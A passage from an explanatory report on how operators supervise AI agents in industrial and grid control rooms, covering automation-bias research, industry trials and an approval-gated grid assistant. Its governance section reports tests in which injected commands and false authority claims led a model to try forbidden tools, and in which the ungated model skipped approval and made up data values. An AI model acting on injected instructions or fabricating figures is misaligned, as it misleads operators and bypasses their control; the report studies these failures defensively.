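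The second result doesn't show that an operator whose only task is to watch an agent is safe from complacency, because the automation in this experiment failed between two and seven times every ten minutes. An agent in a control room might fail once a month. When an experiment includes several failures, people often miss the first and do better on later ones because they have come to expect them. Detection rates from such experiments therefore probably overstate how often operators would catch an unexpected failure.

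Experienced professionals also make errors of commission. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) gave airline pilots in a simulator a false automated warning of an engine fire, while the other instruments showed no fire. The pilots shut the engine down, although they said in interviews that they wouldn't shut down an engine because of such a warning alone.

In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued that complacency and automation bias both result from where people direct their attention. A person with several tasks neglects the one that seems to run without help. If nothing bad happens, the neglect looks justified, so the person checks even less. People can also look at the right information without attending to it. Some participants in the reviewed experiments opened every display they needed to see that the automated advice was wrong, and followed it anyway.

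Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and bias in both experts and novices, and in both individuals and teams. Practice didn't eliminate complacency, and neither training nor instructions to verify the automation's advice reliably prevented bias. They found that training helped somewhat when it exposed people to actual failures of the automation, which made them check more than a warning alone did. In a control room, a notice telling operators to verify every proposal, or a second person looking at the same display, will probably achieve less than managers expect.

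Some of the neglect is sensible. If an agent is wrong once in 500 proposals and a full check takes two minutes, an operator who checks everything spends nearly 17 hours for each error found. That may be worthwhile if the error could black out a city, but the operator's other duties could also prevent a blackout. It is unfair to call the operator complacent after an accident unless somebody can say how much checking would have been right before it.

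Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris (1995) studied what happens when people take back control from automation. Their participants chose routes with the help of an expert system, a program that applies rules to reach a recommendation. The five conditions were no automation, advice only, action with the person's consent, action unless the person vetoed it, and full automation. When the expert system failed and participants had to choose for themselves, they decided more slowly after working with automation, especially full automation.

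The participants still took in the basic facts, but they understood less of what the facts meant. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the main cause was a change from working things out to passively receiving answers. This is called the out-of-the-loop problem. Partial automation, which left people some part in the decision, reduced awareness less than full automation did. Because the experiment used a simple navigation task, it is better evidence of why awareness fades than of how many seconds a grid operator would lose.

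### Does more automation make failures worse?

Researchers mainly disagree about whether such results hold for professionals in realistic conditions. In 2014 Linda Onnasch and three colleagues combined 18 experiments that varied the degree of automation. The degree is higher when a machine does more of the work and when it handles later stages, such as choosing and acting. More automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but it also worsened situation awareness and performance when the automation failed. The harm was most likely once the automation moved from analysing information to choosing actions, as an agent that proposes a redispatch does.

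Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying in the title of a NASA talk by Wickens (2021), *The higher the tree, the harder it falls*. The team acknowledged that few of the 18 experiments had real operators doing complex work.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested how the degree of automation affected operators in a full nuclear plant simulator. Eight licensed crews worked through test procedures for the plant's pressure relief system, both manually and with three degrees of help from a computerised procedure system. In each scenario a valve failed to close, and the crew had to deal with it. More automation didn't worsen the crews' response to the fault or change their workload, and it improved their situation awareness.

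The data came from a 2002 experiment. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) describes it alongside an earlier experiment, in which participants worked alone in a simulator belonging to the French utility EDF. The slides describe those participants as mostly engineers at one point and as licensed operators at another, so the earlier experiment is weaker evidence about professionals.

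| Measure | Onnasch's 18 studies, with more automation | EDF simulator | Licensed crews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | Better | Better | Not measured |
| Performance when something fails | Worse | No effect found | No effect found |
| Situation awareness | Worse | No effect found | Better |
| Workload | Lower | No effect found | No effect found |

Jamieson and Skraaning also re-examined a 2009 study in which automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to 50% power. They looked for moments when operators had fallen out of the loop and found 17 probable cases. After plant experts examined these, they concluded that the expected drop in performance had not occurred.

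In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues raised five objections to the experiment with licensed crews. The most important is that the procedure system kept working when the valve failed. The lumberjack effect concerns people whose automated help disappears or misleads them. These crews still had working help, so it would be no surprise if more of it did them no harm.

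They also objected to the measure of situation awareness. Operators rated how important various plant measurements were, which a well-trained person could do without knowing whether a particular valve was open at the time. The improvement was borderline, because a difference that large would turn up by chance about one time in 20.

The sample was also small, at eight crews. With that number, a simple comparison of two conditions has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about 1.2 standard deviations, which is very large. The study found no effect on the crews' response to the fault, but it could have missed a considerable one. Wickens and colleagues add that without a measure of routine performance, nobody could compare the gain in normal running with the loss in a failure.

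The fifth objection concerns the operators' own reports of more out-of-the-loop difficulty with more automation, a statistically clear result. Jamieson and Skraaning gave it little weight because performance hadn't changed, which seems too dismissive. People can feel they are losing track before it affects their work, particularly in an experiment where they expect a fault in every scenario.

The two sides then disagreed about what counts as an automation failure. Skraaning and Jamieson argued in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024) that researchers had defined it too narrowly. In most experiments, the automation stops working or gives a wrong answer for no apparent reason. Real accidents are often less clear-cut. Skraaning (2024), in *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants*, cites the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, where the flight control software worked as designed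 but received unreliable input.

Skraaning calls this a systemic failure. The category also includes automation that hides a fault by compensating for it, so that nobody sees a trend until it is out of control. Bainbridge described this danger in 1983. The agent with the outdated line limit is another example. Only its input is wrong, so testing its reasoning wouldn't reveal the problem.

Experimenters have rarely studied such failures. Kanaan and Donmez (2024) found only two examples in the research on automated driving. Skraaning's group has planned experiments on systemic failures, testing operators one at a time in a simulator of a small modular reactor.

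Other nuclear research partly supports the lumberjack effect. Tao compared paper, electronic and computer-based emergency procedures. Operators performed better and had a lower mental workload with more automation, but their situation awareness fell.

Both sides may be right about different failures. An agent can make operators better at dealing with a stuck valve but worse at noticing when the agent is wrong. The nuclear experiments are decent evidence for the first effect but hardly test the second. The laboratory findings are still the better guide for an operator who supervises an agent, though the size of the effect in a real control room is uncertain.

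### Agents that explain themselves

Most of the automation in these experiments gave people a light, a number or a short instruction. An AI agent built on a language model can also explain its reasons in fluent prose. The blog post *AI and the ironies of automation* applies Bainbridge's argument to people who supervise AI agents in office work. The analogy is good, but some of the findings carry over better than others.

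The findings about attention should apply almost unchanged to AI agents. They depend on the operator having other work and on the automation having a good record, and neither has much to do with how the automation communicates. Better agents could make the problem worse, since the operator will go longer without seeing an error.

Older automation sometimes failed visibly, with a blank display or an absurd number, but a language model's prose can be just as polished when it is wrong. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2025) found that people overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the models' usual explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the extra length added no accuracy. People judged the answers better when the explanations were reworded to reflect the model's actual confidence.

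Explanations don't necessarily help people tell good advice from bad. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 people answered questions with a language model's help. Explanations made them rely more on the model whether it was right or wrong. They relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. Explanations are therefore most useful when they give readers something to check.

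Those participants were members of the public, but trained professionals have similar trouble. Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. All could consult advice from ChatGPT on six written cases. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73% on diagnostic accuracy, against 85% for the other doctors. Because the researchers planted the errors, the result doesn't depend on how good the model was. A better model would make fewer such errors, but that alone wouldn't make doctors better at catching them.

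None of these three experiments took place in a control room. Their participants worked on separate written questions, while an operator follows one process for hours and may have information about it that the agent lacks. That information could make operators harder to mislead, as long as they keep it up to date.

A good explanation might also weaken an operator's understanding of the grid. Bainbridge noted that people remember information better when they have had to work out what it means, and wondered how much operators would learn from a display so clear that they didn't have to think. An operator who reads a well-written summary of the grid at 10 a.m. may understand every sentence and still have a poorer picture of the grid at 11 than someone who had to piece it together from the displays.

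However, Wickens described benefits from automation transparency, meaning displays of what the automation is doing and why, in an experiment with an imperfect aid for air traffic controllers. Much probably depends on what the agent discloses. If its explanation ends with "no other limits exceeded", an operator who agreed to 400 MW by phone 40 minutes ago has nothing to compare with that figure. If it ends with "second line at 410 MW, limit 450 MW", the wrong number is on the screen and the operator has a fair chance of spotting it.

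## What are AI agents doing in control rooms now?

A few real control rooms use AI agents, mostly in trials, and industries differ widely in how much they let the agents do. A petrochemical plant has let an AI agent correct faults in a running process. Grid companies use AI mainly for forecasts and advice. A British project has tested air traffic agents in detail, but only on simulated aircraft.

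| System | What it does | Advises or acts | Who can stop it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experion Cognition (petrochemicals) | Detects abnormal conditions and corrects them | Both | Honeywell's launch announcement doesn't specify | Trial in a working plant |
| Experion Operations Assistant (oil refining) | Predicts disturbances and suggests responses to alarms | Advises | Nothing happens unless the operator acts | Pilot in a working refinery |
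| GridOptions (power grids) | Sets out options with evidence for and against each | Advises | The operator chooses | In a grid control room |
| eGridGPT (power grids) | Finds procedures, simulates actions and recommends one | Advises | The operator decides | A design and one preliminary test |
| Hawk and Falcon (air traffic) | Give instructions to aircraft | Act | No controller supervised the tests | Simulator |

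### A plastics plant in Abu Dhabi

The most ambitious of these trials took place at Borouge's plastics plant in Ruwais, Abu Dhabi. In June 2025 Borouge and Honeywell, an American supplier of industrial control systems, agreed to look for uses for "agentic AI", according to Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Borouge collaborates with Honeywell on AI powered innovation*. The companies ran trials that year and announced in January 2026 that they had completed a proof of concept in live production.

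In *Industrial AI Is Ready for More Authority*, Ford (2026) writes on Honeywell's behalf that the agent at Ruwais identified and corrected abnormal situations by itself, "with minimal operator oversight". Ford calls this closed-loop operation, which means the corrections went to the process without waiting for approval, so the operator was at most on the loop. "Minimal oversight" could mean the operator watched each correction and could cancel it, or only found out afterwards. Ford argues that companies need explicit rules for what AI may execute and when people take precedence, but doesn't describe the rules at Ruwais.

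The trial showed that an agent can detect some abnormal situations in a working plant and act on them. The gains the companies advertise are projections. In the January statement, *Honeywell Powers Industry-First AI Autonomous Energy Facility* (2026), Borouge put the potential at up to 20% more efficiency, 20% less downtime and operating costs up to 15% lower. Measuring a 20% cut in downtime would require comparing long periods with and without the agent, and the statement contains no such comparison. It also omits how many faults the agent corrected, how many of its corrections were wrong and how often an operator stepped in.

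Honeywell (2026) launched the system as a product, Experion Cognition, on 9 June and said it would go on sale in the third quarter. Jim Masso, who runs Honeywell's process automation business, said it "brings autonomous control rooms into production". In the same announcement, Borouge was more cautious, planning only to demonstrate the technology further and assess whether to extend it to other facilities.

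The third quarter ended in September, and Honeywell doesn't appear to have confirmed a release. Control Global's *Honeywell previews Experion Cognition release* (2026), a trade magazine article, gave the date only as later in the year. Two other products with similar names came out in October. They are Forge Plant Cognition, covered in dpa-AFX's *Honeywell Launches Forge Plant Cognition* (2026), and Forge Cognition, which is for managing buildings. Lichtenberg's *Honeywell Technologies launches a 'brain behind the building' with Nvidia and Dell* (2026) reports that the company's chief technology officer expects humans to run Forge Cognition for now.

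Whether Ruwais was an "industry first" depends on the definition. PTQ's *Refining India 2025* (2025) describes an AI controller at the Japanese company ENEOS that adjusted a column's settings without operator intervention and cut the column's steam use by about 40%. But it controlled only that column, so it was more like a very good control loop than an agent that finds and fixes different problems around a plant.

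Experion Cognition is meant to act before an alarm sounds, which could make it harder to supervise. Honeywell reports that in several pilots the product's predictions came an average of 5 to 10 minutes before the alarm. If a valve is slowly sticking and the agent keeps compensating by opening another, the fault gets worse without setting off an alarm, which is the danger Bainbridge described. Honeywell hopes the product will let each operator cover more of a plant and let less experienced operators run plants with a veteran's knowledge, but an inexperienced operator with more equipment to watch is less likely to notice such a fault.

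### Earlier warnings at Port Arthur

TotalEnergies, the French oil company, gave AI a smaller role at its refinery in Port Arthur, Texas. In October 2024 it began a pilot with Honeywell on the delayed coker, a unit that heats heavy residual oil to break it into lighter products and solid coke. A steam turbine drives the unit's compressor. When a boiler falters, steam pressure drops and the compressor can shut down, and the refinery then burns off gas in a flare. Operators can prevent this by cutting the steam to less important equipment, if they have enough warning.

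Honeywell's Experion Operations Assistant warns operators of events before the alarm and leaves the response to them. It is closer to the advisory software control rooms already had than to an AI agent. Honeywell (2025) reported that, in preliminary results, it forecast five events an average of 12 minutes ahead of the alarm. The target was 10 to 15 minutes, according to Control Global's *Honeywell’s predictive AI proves itself at TotalEnergies* (2025).

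Control Global's *Honeywell AI pilot aids coker unit operations at TotalEnergies refinery* (2026) reports newer results that Thomas Klein, a process control engineer at the refinery, gave in June 2026. The warnings now came 10 to 18 minutes ahead, and operators had acted on at least two of them. Klein also said that accuracy had "increased by 85%", which could mean that it rose to 85% or that it nearly doubled from an unstated figure.

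The warnings were useful, but too few to establish how reliable the software is. Neither article reports how many pressure dips it missed or how many false warnings it gave. Even if those five dips were the only ones, software that catches just 55% of dips would catch all five about one time in 20.

TotalEnergies had mixed results with its other models. One predicted when the coke drums would be ready to switch and was right 75% of the time, but switching also depends on conditions that the model doesn't cover, so the refinery dropped it. Another predicted when to clear coke from the heater tubes. It was also about 75% accurate, and its output closely matched operators' experience. A separate tool uses past events and plant diagrams to offer guidance on alarms from more than 300 measurement points. The refinery's own experts approved its advice, and Klein considered it most valuable for newer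 operators. TotalEnergies is still evaluating it.

Klein was speaking at Honeywell's own conference, and Control Global's *Honeywell Users Group* labels the coverage as sponsored. But Klein also reported a model that didn't work, which makes the account more credible than a list of successes would be. The pilot also carried less risk than the one at Ruwais, because a false warning at Port Arthur wastes an operator's time, while an agent that acts on a false detection changes the process.

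### From manuals to tools on the grid

Grid operators have to follow NERC's reliability standards, which ran to 1,926 pages in 2023, and regional and company procedures that add thousands more (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024, *eGridGPT*). The team, led by the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory, proposed a language model that would find the relevant procedure and suggest what to do. It would test the suggestion in a digital twin, a physics-based simulation of the grid, before recommending it. Choi and colleagues left the decision to the operator because eGridGPT can't carry out its suggestions and isn't legally accountable for them.

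Testing a proposal in simulation is sensible, but it wouldn't have caught the error in the 4 a.m. example, because the digital twin would have used the same outdated limit of 450 MW.

Choi and colleagues report only one test, and it was of office work. Grid companies keep one computer model for real-time operation and another for planning, and the same equipment often has different names in each. The team had a language model match the names, then used the converted grid model to simulate a disturbance. The power flows and frequency closely matched those from the operating model. This is useful to engineers, but no operator had to use the system to deal with an overload. The team's example prompt was for Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, so the test is also weak evidence of what current models can do.

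In eGridGPT, the language model was intended to work alongside simulations and displays. Later research prototypes, including an assistant for the Greek grid, let the model call grid software itself. An operator who supervises such an agent needs to judge its recommendation and also check whether it ran the right study on the right data.

Utilities' everyday use of AI is less ambitious. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand* (Wilden, 2026) lists demand forecasting and deciding which equipment to maintain first. Santee Cooper, a South Carolina utility, is working with Google on forecasts, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. GridOptions, which leaves the choice to the operator, is the clearest example of AI advice inside a grid control room. More may follow, since the US Department of Energy is funding tools to support operators in real time, according to *AI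 Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026).

Poor record-keeping is one reason utilities haven't gone further. An expert told Wilden that most utilities couldn't trace what information an AI system had used, what it did and why. In the 4 a.m. case, a record of those steps would show that the agent took the second line's limit from the database and never read the operator's log. Without it, investigators would have the operator's approval but little evidence of what led to it. Regulators have also begun to look at utilities' reliance on AI. Utility Dive reports that auditors in New York warned of the risk in utilities' "growing dependency".

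### Agents on the trainee controllers' course

Air traffic controllers still make their own decisions. Their software predicts flight paths and identifies possible conflicts between aircraft, but it doesn't suggest what to do, according to *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026). The paper describes ARGOS, a prototype from the European agency Eurocontrol, as the closest any system has come to automating those decisions, but it isn't yet in operation.

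Carvell and colleagues work on Project Bluebird, a partnership between the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Exeter and NATS, Britain's main air traffic control provider. They adapted the first course NATS gives new trainees, a five-month programme with about 30 simulator exercises in a fictional airspace called Medway. The course is much simpler than real air traffic control, but its requirements come from British regulations, so it offers a more realistic standard than the simplified problems researchers usually set their agents.

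The team tested two agents, Hawk and Falcon, neither of which is a language model. Hawk follows a decision tree that the team built from expert interviews and training materials. Falcon represents each aircraft's route as a series of points and altitudes, then repeatedly varies the routes to search for a set that is safe and efficient.

Each agent controlled traffic in three 30-minute exercises from the course's final assessments, which the team had kept out of the training material. An instructor watched each run and graded the agent on a four-point scale for safety, controlling (how well it directs aircraft), planning, and coordination with neighbouring airspace. A separate assessor read the reports and gave the overall verdicts. As with human trainees, an agent had to be satisfactory in every area to pass.

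| Agent and test date | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Hawk, January 2025 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |

Hawk improved because its developers acted on the instructors' comments. For example, three aircraft failed to reach the altitude agreed with the next sector in the first round, but they all did in the second. The team appears to have used the same three exercises both times, so some of the improvement may not carry over to new traffic.

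Neither agent passed, even though all aircraft in their exercises stayed at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically, as the rules require. The instructors applied a stricter standard, which trainees are taught: instructions must stay safe even if the wind changes, the pilot responds late or the controller can't speak to the pilot again. If an aircraft has to climb towards another's path, a careful controller first clears it to a level 1,000 feet below the other aircraft. A controller who clears it all the way up and plans to turn it later must be able to give that second instruction in time. For Hawk, the assessor noted six failures to ensure separation in this way and one unsafe instruction.

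This standard would also help a person supervising an agent. If every instruction is safe without a follow-up, the supervisor has more time to notice a mistake. The supervisor has very little time if the agent relies on a series of well-timed corrections to keep aircraft apart.

Carvell and colleagues also checked whether instructors agree about what good control looks like. At least seven instructors independently graded each of 19 scenarios, which mixed runs by human trainees with runs by agents. The average rank correlation between instructors was 0.59, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. The team calls the agreement strong, which is a little generous. Instructors broadly agree on which runs are better, but a run's grade still depends partly on who grades it. Instructors were about as consistent in grading agents as in grading people, so unfamiliar machine behaviour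 didn't seem to confuse them.

"Human-in-the-loop" in the paper's title refers to these instructors, who graded the agents but didn't approve the agents' instructions. The tests therefore measured how well an agent controls traffic on its own, not how well a controller would supervise one. The team left the course's communication and human factors requirements for later.

*A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes another Bluebird agent, Mallard, which addresses safety more directly by simulating up to the next hour of traffic before it commits to a plan. It tests each plan with different winds and pilots who are slow to respond, and with 15 minutes in which no further instructions get through. If any aircraft come too close, it looks for another plan. Mallard depends on fixed satellite-guided routes, which leave it far fewer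 options to search. So far it has resolved conflicts in simplified simulations, and British controllers who walked through its decisions found them similar to their own reasoning.

### Nuclear plants

*AI in nuclear operations* (Martin and Tylecote, 2026), a sponsored article, reports that nuclear utilities have had mixed results with AI. This finding covers nuclear operations in general, so it doesn't show how many plants, if any, have an AI agent working alongside reactor operators.

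AI advice could help reactor and turbine operators change a plant's output, since at short notice they often have time to prepare only one scenario. Software could compare several and leave every adjustment to the operators. Researchers are also developing agents for nuclear control rooms, such as NuHF-Claw. The simulator experiments on computerised procedures are better evidence of how automation affects nuclear crews than any general survey of AI adoption, although the systems they tested followed steps that people had written in advance, while an agent would choose its own.

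### Measuring the people as well

The published accounts of Ruwais, Port Arthur and Project Bluebird describe how the agent or the process performed, but not whether operators became more or less tired, how many of the software's errors they missed, or how well they could take over if it stopped. Klein said that operators at Port Arthur valued the steam warnings, but operators who value a tool may still check it too little.

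Missed errors are the hardest of these to measure in a working plant because a good agent makes few errors. If an agent makes 20 proposals in each 12-hour shift and one in 500 is wrong, the control room would see a wrong proposal about every 12 days, and collecting 30 would take about a year. Nobody would introduce errors into a live refinery to speed this up. A simulator can present 30 errors in a few days, but operators would probably catch more of them there than at work.

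Takeover is easier to test. During steady running, a company could switch the agent off for a planned hour and record how well operators manage without it. Because operators would be expecting the test, it would overstate how well they take over. To study fatigue, the company could measure operators' eyelids before and after shifts, as Zhang and colleagues did with air traffic controllers, and compare shifts with and without the agent. These measurements would be especially useful at Ruwais, where the agent makes corrections without waiting for an operator's approval.

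## How can an agent be built so that the operator stays in charge?

An operator is in charge of an agent if the agent can't act without the operator's permission and the operator can tell when to refuse. Engineers can enforce the permission requirement in software, and recent tests suggest that this works reliably. Helping operators judge a proposal is harder, because it depends on what the display shows and how people respond to it.

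### One request, step by step

*A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos, 2026) describes an assistant that answers operators' questions about the Greek transmission grid by running studies on a digital twin. Suppose an operator asks what would happen at 6 p.m. if a certain line disconnected. A language model reads the question but can't run the simulation itself. It can only write a structured message, which is either a request to use a named tool with certain inputs or a final answer.

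The message goes to a separate program, the governance layer, which checks that the tool is on a list of nine, that the inputs are valid (an impossible date fails) and that the model isn't repeating a call. Some tools have side effects, meaning that they start or change something instead of only looking it up. The line-outage simulation counts as one of these, so the layer stops, shows the operator the proposal and asks for approval. Once the operator approves, a conventional solver calculates the power flows.

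The layer then condenses the results into numbered facts, each with its unit, its time and the tool that produced it. The model refers to these facts by number in its answer, and the layer fills in the values. If the model writes a figure of its own, the layer replaces the answer with a plain summary of the results. The layer also logs every request, refusal and approval, which investigators would need after an accident.

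### Four rules

The layer enforces four rules. To see what each rule contributes, the team switched off its checks and reran the relevant tests.

| Rule | What happened with the check off |
|---|---|
| Only tools on the list can run | All 9 requests for other tools got through, though they failed because no such tools existed |
| A request can take at most five steps | 33 of 78 runs went over the limit, one of them with 14 tool calls |
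| Nothing with side effects runs without approval | All 45 runs that needed approval went ahead without it |
| Numbers come from the tools' results, not from the model | 9 of 132 answers contained figures that the results didn't support |

Putting the same rules in the model's instructions would be simpler but less reliable, because a model weighs its instructions against everything else it reads, and an attacker may have written some of that. The tests included requests with false claims of authority to skip approval, and commands hidden in the descriptions of grid equipment. In the main round of tests, the model tried to use a forbidden tool 15 times when given inputs like these. The layer blocked every attempt, because its check doesn't depend on what the model has read.

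The rule about numbers guarantees where a figure came from, but not that it is right. The Greek prototype splits the country's measured load equally among 20 points on a simplified grid, so a line flow can come straight from the solver and still differ from the flow on the real line.

### What an approval covers

Each approval uses up a token, a code that works only once and only for one user, session, tool and set of inputs. These restrictions would matter more for an agent that could change the output of power stations.

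The token has to be valid only for the exact inputs approved. Otherwise, a confused or manipulated agent could get approval to shift 75 MW and then shift 175 MW. Permission to simulate a redispatch shouldn't also allow the agent to carry it out. The token also has to expire after one use, because a duplicated message could otherwise move another 75 MW.

The token works only for one user and session, so the person named on the approval is the one who had the proposal on screen. Neither a colleague at the next desk nor the operator who takes over at 7 a.m. can use it. It expires after five minutes by default, so nobody can approve at 4:20 a.m. a change that the agent based on the flows at 4 a.m. The operator has to use the approval prompt. Typing "go ahead" into the chat doesn't count, because the software would have to interpret a sentence to determine whether it had permission.

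### The same rules at 4 a.m.

Mylonas and colleagues' assistant couldn't have made the 4 a.m. change, because none of its nine tools can switch a line or adjust a power station. The three tools that need approval only start a simulation or a forecast. But a grid company could add a redispatch tool under the same four rules.

The agent's proposal to move 75 MW from station A to station B would pass every check. The layer would display the second line's predicted 410 MW beside the outdated limit of 450 MW, then wait for the operator. If the operator approved, the second line would exceed its temporary limit of 400 MW even though the agent had obeyed every rule.

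The company could add a rule to catch this particular error. Operators would enter temporary limits in a form that the layer reads, as well as in the log, and the layer would refuse any proposal that exceeded the lower of the two limits. This would be cheap and worth doing, but it would cover only the kinds of fact that somebody had thought to put in a form, so a phone call about smoke near a substation would still be known only to the person who took it.

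### What 1,416 clean runs show

The team tested the assistant on 118 tasks, which ranged from looking up a day's peak load to handling missing data, failed services and deliberate attacks. The main model was Mistral-Nemo 12B, which is small enough to run on a company's own hardware. Over five rounds (590 runs), it completed 93.7% of all tasks. It chose the right tool and inputs in 96.5% of the 310 runs that tested this. The team also ran three rounds with each of four models (1,416 runs). The models completed between 90% and 94% of the tasks, and no run broke any of the four rules.

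A clean record doesn't prove that violations are impossible, but it does limit how common they can be. If each run obeys the rules with probability p, the chance that n runs in a row all obey them is pⁿ. The usual lower bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

- pⁿ = 0.05
- p = 0.05^(1/n)

For 1,416 runs, p is 0.9979, so the tests are compatible with a violation rate of up to about one in 470.

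That bound is too generous for the approval rule, because most of the tasks didn't call for anything that needed approval and so hardly tested it. For the 180 runs that did, the same formula gives 98.3%, or a violation rate of up to one in 60. The formula also assumes that the runs are independent, but many repeated the same task, and only 87 of the 118 requests had different wording. Mylonas and colleagues present the bounds as a description of the benchmark, not of live operation.

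The layer's design is better evidence than the statistics, because every tool request passes through the same few checks, which don't change when the model does. The main remaining risk is errors in the layer's own code, which the team hasn't yet formally verified.

For comparison, the team removed the layer and let the same model use the tools directly. All 45 runs that needed approval went ahead without it. That isn't surprising, since the software no longer required approval, but it shows that the model's own caution was no substitute for the gate. More worryingly, every number was supported in only 39.2% of the model's answers, compared with 100% under the full system. When the data for a question were missing, the model made up values in all 30 runs.

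When a simple rule-based program replaced the language model and the layer stayed in place, the assistant broke no rules. But it completed only 77% of the ordinary tasks, compared with 92% for the full system, partly because it couldn't handle requests that needed two steps.

In all of these tests, the test software took the operator's place and approved the proposals automatically. The results therefore show that the assistant waits for approval, but not that a person would give or refuse it wisely.

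The model's mistakes suggest what an operator would have to catch. In three runs, the model's proposal included only one of the two lines named in the request. The gate held these proposals for approval, as it does all others, but it doesn't check whether an action matches the request. In other runs, the model fetched solar output instead of wind, or simulated the wrong hour. Each answer stated its source correctly, so an attentive reader could have noticed the mistake. Mylonas and colleagues plan to test in a simulated control room whether operators do notice.

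### One recommendation, several options or evidence

An operator who remembers the phone call at 3:20 can't fix the agent's proposal by moving less power. Each megawatt that moves from station A to station B takes two-thirds of a megawatt off the first line and adds 0.4 to the second. Relieving the first line takes a shift of at least 60 MW, but the second line reaches its temporary limit after 50 MW. Suppose the operator could instead move 100 MW from A to a more expensive station, C, which would bring the first line down to 490 MW and raise the second to only 390 MW. The display affects how easily the operator finds this out.

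| Display | What it shows at 4 a.m. | What is left to the operator |
|---|---|---|
| One recommendation | Moving 75 MW from A to B clears the overload | Finding the flaw, then working out another remedy |
| Several options with consequences | A to B leaves the second line at 410 MW; A to C leaves it at 390 MW but costs more | Comparing the options |
| Evidence on the operator's own plan | The operator enters A to C; it clears the overload and spares the second line, but costs more | Thinking of a plan first |

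Even if the agent doesn't know about the damaged fitting, a list of options has the advantage of drawing attention to the second line, because that is where the options differ.

The options an agent offers have to differ, since three versions of the same action would not help the operator. According to Leyli-abadi and colleagues, GridOptions, the tool already in a grid control room, searches for solutions that are both good and unlike each other. *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (2023) describes a prototype with a single setting for the balance between switching lines and redispatch. The prototype shows several candidate actions with their projected effects on the grid.

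The agent should also show how soon the operator must act on each option. In *Towards an AI assistant for power grid operators*, Marot, Rozier and colleagues (2020) imagine an operator at 7 a.m. with two possible incidents ahead. One might happen at about 9:00 and has three remedies. The other might happen at about 8:30 and has only one, which the operator must start within a couple of minutes. A display that ranked remedies by cost could easily put the only urgent one far down the list.

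The most radical of the three formats shows evidence on the operator's own plan. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) calls this evaluative AI. The person chooses which possibilities to examine, and the software supplies evidence for and against each. The software may help rule out unlikely options, but it doesn't have to recommend any.

Early tests of this idea have had mixed results. In two experiments, *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) found that people using this approach made more accurate decisions and relied less on wrong advice than people who got a recommendation with an explanation, but ignored good advice slightly more often. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) found no significant improvement, and its participants didn't engage much with the evidence. Low engagement is a serious problem for a night shift, because this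 format relies on the operator to come up with a plan, which is hardest when they are tired.

### Pilots and the full airport

The best evidence on display formats for this purpose comes from cockpits. In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) put 32 professional pilots in a flight simulator with a tool for choosing an alternative airport. One group of eight saw up to three recommendations. Another saw no recommendations, only highlights of possible problems at nearby airports throughout the flight. A third group had the highlights in normal flight and recommendations in an emergency, and a fourth had only a table of facts.

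In one scenario, a power cut closed Hamburg airport about an hour before the flight was due to land there. The tool's top recommendation was Hanover, the usual alternative. But Hanover was filling up with other flights diverted from Hamburg, and the tool had no traffic data. As with the damaged fitting, the advice was sound except for a fact that the pilot had to supply.

Six of the eight pilots with recommendations alone chose Hanover without considering traffic, compared with four of eight with highlights alone, three of eight with both recommendations and highlights, and one of eight with only the table. Only the result for recommendations alone was statistically significant, and only barely, because a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in 50 and the team made three such comparisons.

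The highlights also misled some pilots. Berlin's runway was slightly wet, which the pilots considered harmless, but the tool marked it in red and several found the colour hard to ignore. The highlights were partly meant to explain how the tool rated each airport, so the explanation pushed people towards the worse choice.

Combining the two kinds of help looked promising. After an engine failure, pilots who had both decided about two minutes faster than those who had only the table. They had been following the nearby airports during normal flight, so they could compare the recommendation with their own plan. A grid display could similarly mark heavily loaded lines all night, so that the operator would already have the second line in mind when the overload came.

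### Less evidence for a yes

People can also become more inclined to say yes without their overall accuracy changing, so a company that measured only accuracy would miss the shift. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) had 290 people judge whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words, some with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time.

The analysis separates how well people tell true themes from false ones (their sensitivity) from how much evidence they want before saying yes (their threshold). If H is the share of true themes that a person accepts and F is the share of false ones, then:

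- sensitivity = Z(H) − Z(F)
- threshold = −½ [Z(H) + Z(F)]

Z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. A lower threshold means the person says yes on less evidence.

A recommendation lowered the threshold by 0.19 compared with no AI, and a recommendation with an explanation lowered it by 0.34. Evidence without a recommendation did not clearly change the threshold, but participants who received it took about 49 seconds per decision, compared with 29 for those given a plain recommendation. Overall accuracy was about the same in every group.

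If the threshold of a person with a sensitivity of 1 fell by 0.34, from the experiment's baseline of 1.16 to 0.82, they would accept 37% of the true themes instead of 25%, and 9% of the false ones instead of 5%. An operator who changed in the same way would approve more good proposals and nearly twice as many bad ones.

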